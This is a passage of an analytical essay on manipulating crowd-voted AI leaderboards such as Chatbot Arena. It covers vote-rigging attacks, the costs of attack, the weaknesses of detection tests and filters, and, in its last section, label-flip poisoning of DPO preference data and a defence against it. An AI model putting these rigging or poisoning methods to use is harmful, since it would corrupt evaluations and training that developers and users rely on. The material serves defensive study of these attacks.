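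### How a leaderboard resembles a bandit

The models are the arms, and the votes are feedback that anyone can submit. In each round the platform draws two models and learns only about that pair. Chiang and colleagues draw pairs adaptively, favouring those for which one more vote would do most to reduce uncertainty:

chance of drawing a pair ∝ √(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

V is the estimated variance for the pair and n is the number of votes on it. In a simulation, estimating the models' win rates against one another to a given precision took 4,400 votes with this rule and 6,800 with random pairing.

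A bandit is designed to show the best arm, but a leaderboard has to score every model accurately. The leaderboard therefore keeps showing weak models, so a model that fake votes have pushed down still receives genuine votes. This protection can end because, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the operator may retire a model when several providers offer cheaper ones with better scores.

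A voter can judge only the pair on the screen, so the unrestricted injection that Zeng and colleagues studied is impossible here. The attacker is more like the restaurateur who uses fake accounts to rate what the app shows, except that a voter can skip a pair and ask for another.

The scores also depend on one another. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

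where a and b are the two models' scores. The platform fits all the scores together, so a vote on two models can change the rank of a third. An audit of the votes on one model would miss some of the votes that moved it.

### Comparing a voter with earlier voters

Chiang and colleagues' test treats each internet address as one voter and compares that voter's choices with earlier votes on the same pairs. It codes a vote as 0 for the first model in a pair and 1 for the second, then computes

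p = (1 + earlier votes at least as high as this one) / (1 + all earlier votes on the pair)

If a fifth of earlier voters preferred the second model, a new vote for it has a p of about 0.2. To combine the evidence from j votes, the test adds up the logarithms:

M = −2 Σ log p

The platform flags the voter if M exceeds the value that a χ² variable with 2j degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α/5. It checks at five randomly chosen points in the voter's first 100 votes, so that a cheat cannot plan around the checks. Dividing α by five keeps the total risk of a false alarm at about α.

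With α = 0.1, a voter who made the one-in-five choice every time would cross the threshold on the fifteenth vote. A voter who always backed the same model in evenly matched pairs would never cross it, because each vote adds at most 1.4 to M while the threshold rises by more than 2.

As printed, the formula also misses unpopular votes for the first model. Every earlier vote is at least 0, so a vote for the first model always has a p of 1 and adds nothing to M, even if 99% of earlier voters preferred the other model. Whether the test can catch an unpopular choice therefore depends on which model the platform lists first. A two-sided test would avoid this.

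To measure the test's errors, Chiang and colleagues hand-picked 25 anomalous users, such as people who had typed "hi" a hundred times, and 25 normal users with at least 50 votes each. At α = 0.1, the test flagged 13 of the anomalous users (a 52% detection rate) and one of the normal users (a 4% false rejection rate). They report a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 60–70%, but these figures match the share of flagged users who were anomalous (13 of 14) and the share of unflagged users who were normal (24 of 36).

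With so few users, the actual false rejection rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. If 1% of voters were anomalous and the measured rates held, only about 12% of flagged voters would be anomalous. The 25 anomalous users also appear, from their prompts, to have been careless or bored rather than trying to promote a model.

The test has very little data on most voters. The average was 2.7 votes per person, and someone who votes three times has about a 14% chance of reaching any of the five check points. A check after the third vote would raise an alarm only if about 8% of earlier voters had made each of the three choices. *SciArena* (2025), a leaderboard for answers to questions about scientific literature, uses the same test.

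### How many votes change a ranking

The published estimates come from simulations on past votes. The simulated attackers shift the results towards one model by recognising which models wrote the anonymous answers or by influencing which comparisons take place. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) and *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) both used a log of about 1.7 million votes. Fleisig and colleagues used a public set of just over 100,000 votes.

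| Study | Change in rank | Fake votes | Battles opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Huang and colleagues | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Huang and colleagues | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| Min and colleagues | up about 10 places | up to 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Fleisig and colleagues | up 2–3 places | under 2,000 | not given |
| Fleisig and colleagues | up as many as 20 places | up to 10,000 | not given |

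A battle is one comparison of two answers. The attacker in Huang and colleagues' paper votes only when the target model seems to be present, which is rare with so many models. The number of battles is therefore a better measure of the attacker's effort than the number of votes.

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of fake votes needed to move a model grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Arena's text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so moving a model two or three places might take up to 100,000. The number also depends on the gaps between neighbouring models. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move, which helps explain how 322 votes could be enough in a log of 1.7 million.

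Such small attacks are nearly invisible in a model's own results. The model that rose from fifth to fourth already had 47,703 votes. If it had won half of those battles, 322 more wins would raise its win rate from 50% to 50.3%. The arm-level alarm of Wang and colleagues, applied to 129 models with δ = 0.05, allows a margin of 1.8 percentage points after that many records. A small change is enough to reverse the order of these two models because they are almost level, whereas the attack in the restaurant example had to lower an average from 0.70 to 0.13.

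A ranking is harder to disturb if it accounts for uncertainty in the scores. Chiang and colleagues rank one model below another only if the whole confidence interval for its score lies below the other's. Two nearly equal models can then share a rank, and swapping their scores has little effect on the ranking. Min and colleagues count every change in the order of the scores, so their results may overstate the effect on ranks computed with intervals.

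### What the defences catch, and whom they reject

Chatbot Arena had bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users before Huang and colleagues worked with its developers, and it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) report in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that they used a script to get a vote past the site's bot checks in October 2024.

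Huang and colleagues judge such defences by how much they add to the cost of an attack:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × price of an account + N × cost per action + preparation

N is the number of actions and m is the number each account may take. Without defences, almost all of the cost, about $440, is for preparation. If the site allowed 50 battles per account, the 18,000 battles in the table would need 360 accounts. These would add only $32 at nine cents each, the price Viswanath and colleagues found for a new Twitter account. A rate limit therefore works only if accounts are expensive to create, for example because each requires a phone number.

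Huang and colleagues suggest setting the limit at, for example, the median of honest use, but up to half of honest users would then reach it. They also acknowledge that people may behave differently once they have to log in.

Refusing to count votes on repeated prompts makes an attack much more expensive, at an estimated $2.20 per prompt, or nearly $40,000 for 18,000 battles. The rule also discards votes from honest people who ask common questions.

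Huang and colleagues also propose a likelihood test, which calculates how probable a voter's choices would be if the voter followed the crowd's preferences. It rejects the voter if fewer than 1% of simulated honest voters make choices at least as improbable. This test caught attackers who voted at random on models they had no interest in, but not those who followed the public ranking. Min and colleagues found that one attacker could cut the detection rate to 20% by casting some ordinary votes, and still keep more than 85% of the gain in rank.

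The 1% false rejection rate holds only for honest voters who share the crowd's tastes. Suppose the crowd splits 70 to 30 on every pair, and an honest voter with different tastes picks the crowd's favourite half the time. After 50 votes, the test would reject this voter about two times in three.

Honest voters often disagree. When Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to check a sample of battles carefully, the students agreed with the original voters in 73–83% of cases and with one another in 79–90%. Some prompts have no single right answer, and some voters overlook factual errors. Product review sites have the same problem with divisive films, but a leaderboard exists to record these disagreements.

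Huang and colleagues tried publishing slightly false scores to catch attackers who copy the public ranking, since copying the false scores would expose them. Adding more noise to the scores improved detection but also changed the order of the models in the ranking that honest visitors saw.

Min and colleagues tested two more filters. One discards a user's next 200 votes after a long run of identical ones. Even with the threshold set at 100 identical votes, it removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack. Few honest people would trigger it, but an attacker can avoid it by varying their votes.

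The other filter deletes upsets, which are votes against a model that past results make a strong favourite. With the cut-off at a 70% chance of winning, it reduced the strongest attacks' gain from about ten places to six or seven. But if a favourite wins 75% of its battles against a rival, the filter deletes the 25% of honest votes that went to the rival, and the favourite then appears never to lose to it. Of the defences tested, this one probably does the most harm to honest voters.

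Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for voters whose choices always help the same model. This could work for people who vote often. If the board has 300 models and each vote has an even chance of helping any given model, an honest person's first three votes would all help about 37 of the models on average. With 20 votes, the chance that all of them help the same model is about 1 in 3,500.

Some manipulation skews the mix of prompts but uses sincere votes, so there are no false votes to detect. Fleisig and colleagues propose grouping the prompts, for example by language, and giving each group equal weight. That could make the problem worse if some groups are small. Chatbot Arena's early votes covered 149 languages, with 77% of conversations in English. If each language had equal weight, English would count for less than 1% of the score, and a handful of votes in a rare language would count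 as much as all the English votes.

They also tested a ranking rule that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models, to defend against people who add models to raise another model's rank. The rule cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81. At their preferred setting, an honest vote for the model in 50th place counts about a quarter as much as one for the leader.

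### What Arena does now

Under Arena's current policy, a public model normally has the same chance of appearing as any other, with adjustments to protect the leaderboard's integrity and the user's experience. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave the example of showing new and leading models more often. Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, and it reweights votes so that showing some models more often does not bias the scores.

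Neither version describes a test of voters or a filter for suspicious votes. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which Huang and colleagues cite for the earlier defences, is now marked as out of date. In its *FAQ*, Arena says that it counts only votes cast before the models' names appear, and invites people to vote as often as they like. The filters listed for September 2025 in LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) were routine data cleaning that removed requests for images that users had sent to the wrong leaderboard.

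Arena may well run fraud checks without describing them, since publishing a filter's rules helps people evade it. In early 2025 the operator told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. In an archived forum thread, someone claimed, without verification, to have carried out such an attack. The operator replied that an attacker might not notice if the votes were removed, and the commenter gwern pointed out that this reply did not say the votes had been blocked. If Arena does remove votes silently, honest voters can't appeal when theirs are removed.

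The companies that supply the models have closer ties to Arena than most restaurants have to a review site. They can test several unreleased variants in private and receive conversation data from those tests. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to model developers, among others, so its decisions about whether to remove suspicious votes may raise or lower a paying customer's rank. The ranking code is public, but Arena releases only part of its data, so outsiders cannot measure how many honest votes it rejects.

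### False preferences in training data

Developers also train language models on people's choices between two answers, so fake votes can affect how a model behaves as well as where it ranks. Fake votes could enter training data because Arena shares conversations with developers and publishes some of its voting results for research.

Direct preference optimization trains a model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely than the other. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study an attacker who reverses the recorded preference in up to K of N pairs, which is closer to reward poisoning than to injection.

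Their defence does not try to identify the false labels. It calculates how far reversing each pair could change the training:

impact = β × distance between the two answers' features

Here β is a training setting, and the features are numbers that describe an answer. The impact is the same whichever answer carries the "preferred" label, so an attacker can't hide a pair by reversing it. One version of the defence removes the K pairs with the greatest impact, and the other gives high-impact pairs less weight. With removal, the reversed pairs that remain can shift each training step by at most

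K × (greatest remaining impact) / (N − K)

Removing pairs also adds error, even when the data is honest. Suppose a developer has 100,000 pairs and prepares for 2,000 false ones. If none are false, the defence deletes 2,000 honest judgements, all about answers that differ a great deal. If an attacker reverses 2,000 low-impact pairs, the defence deletes the same 2,000 honest judgements and keeps every false one, although each of those can do less damage than a reversed high-impact pair.

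In experiments on three public datasets, removing pairs helped most when the attack concentrated on high-impact ones. Lowering their weights instead gave a more gradual trade-off between resisting the attack and keeping honest data. The guarantees cover a simple class of models, and the tests beyond that class used only small neural networks. The developer must choose K without knowing how many labels are false.
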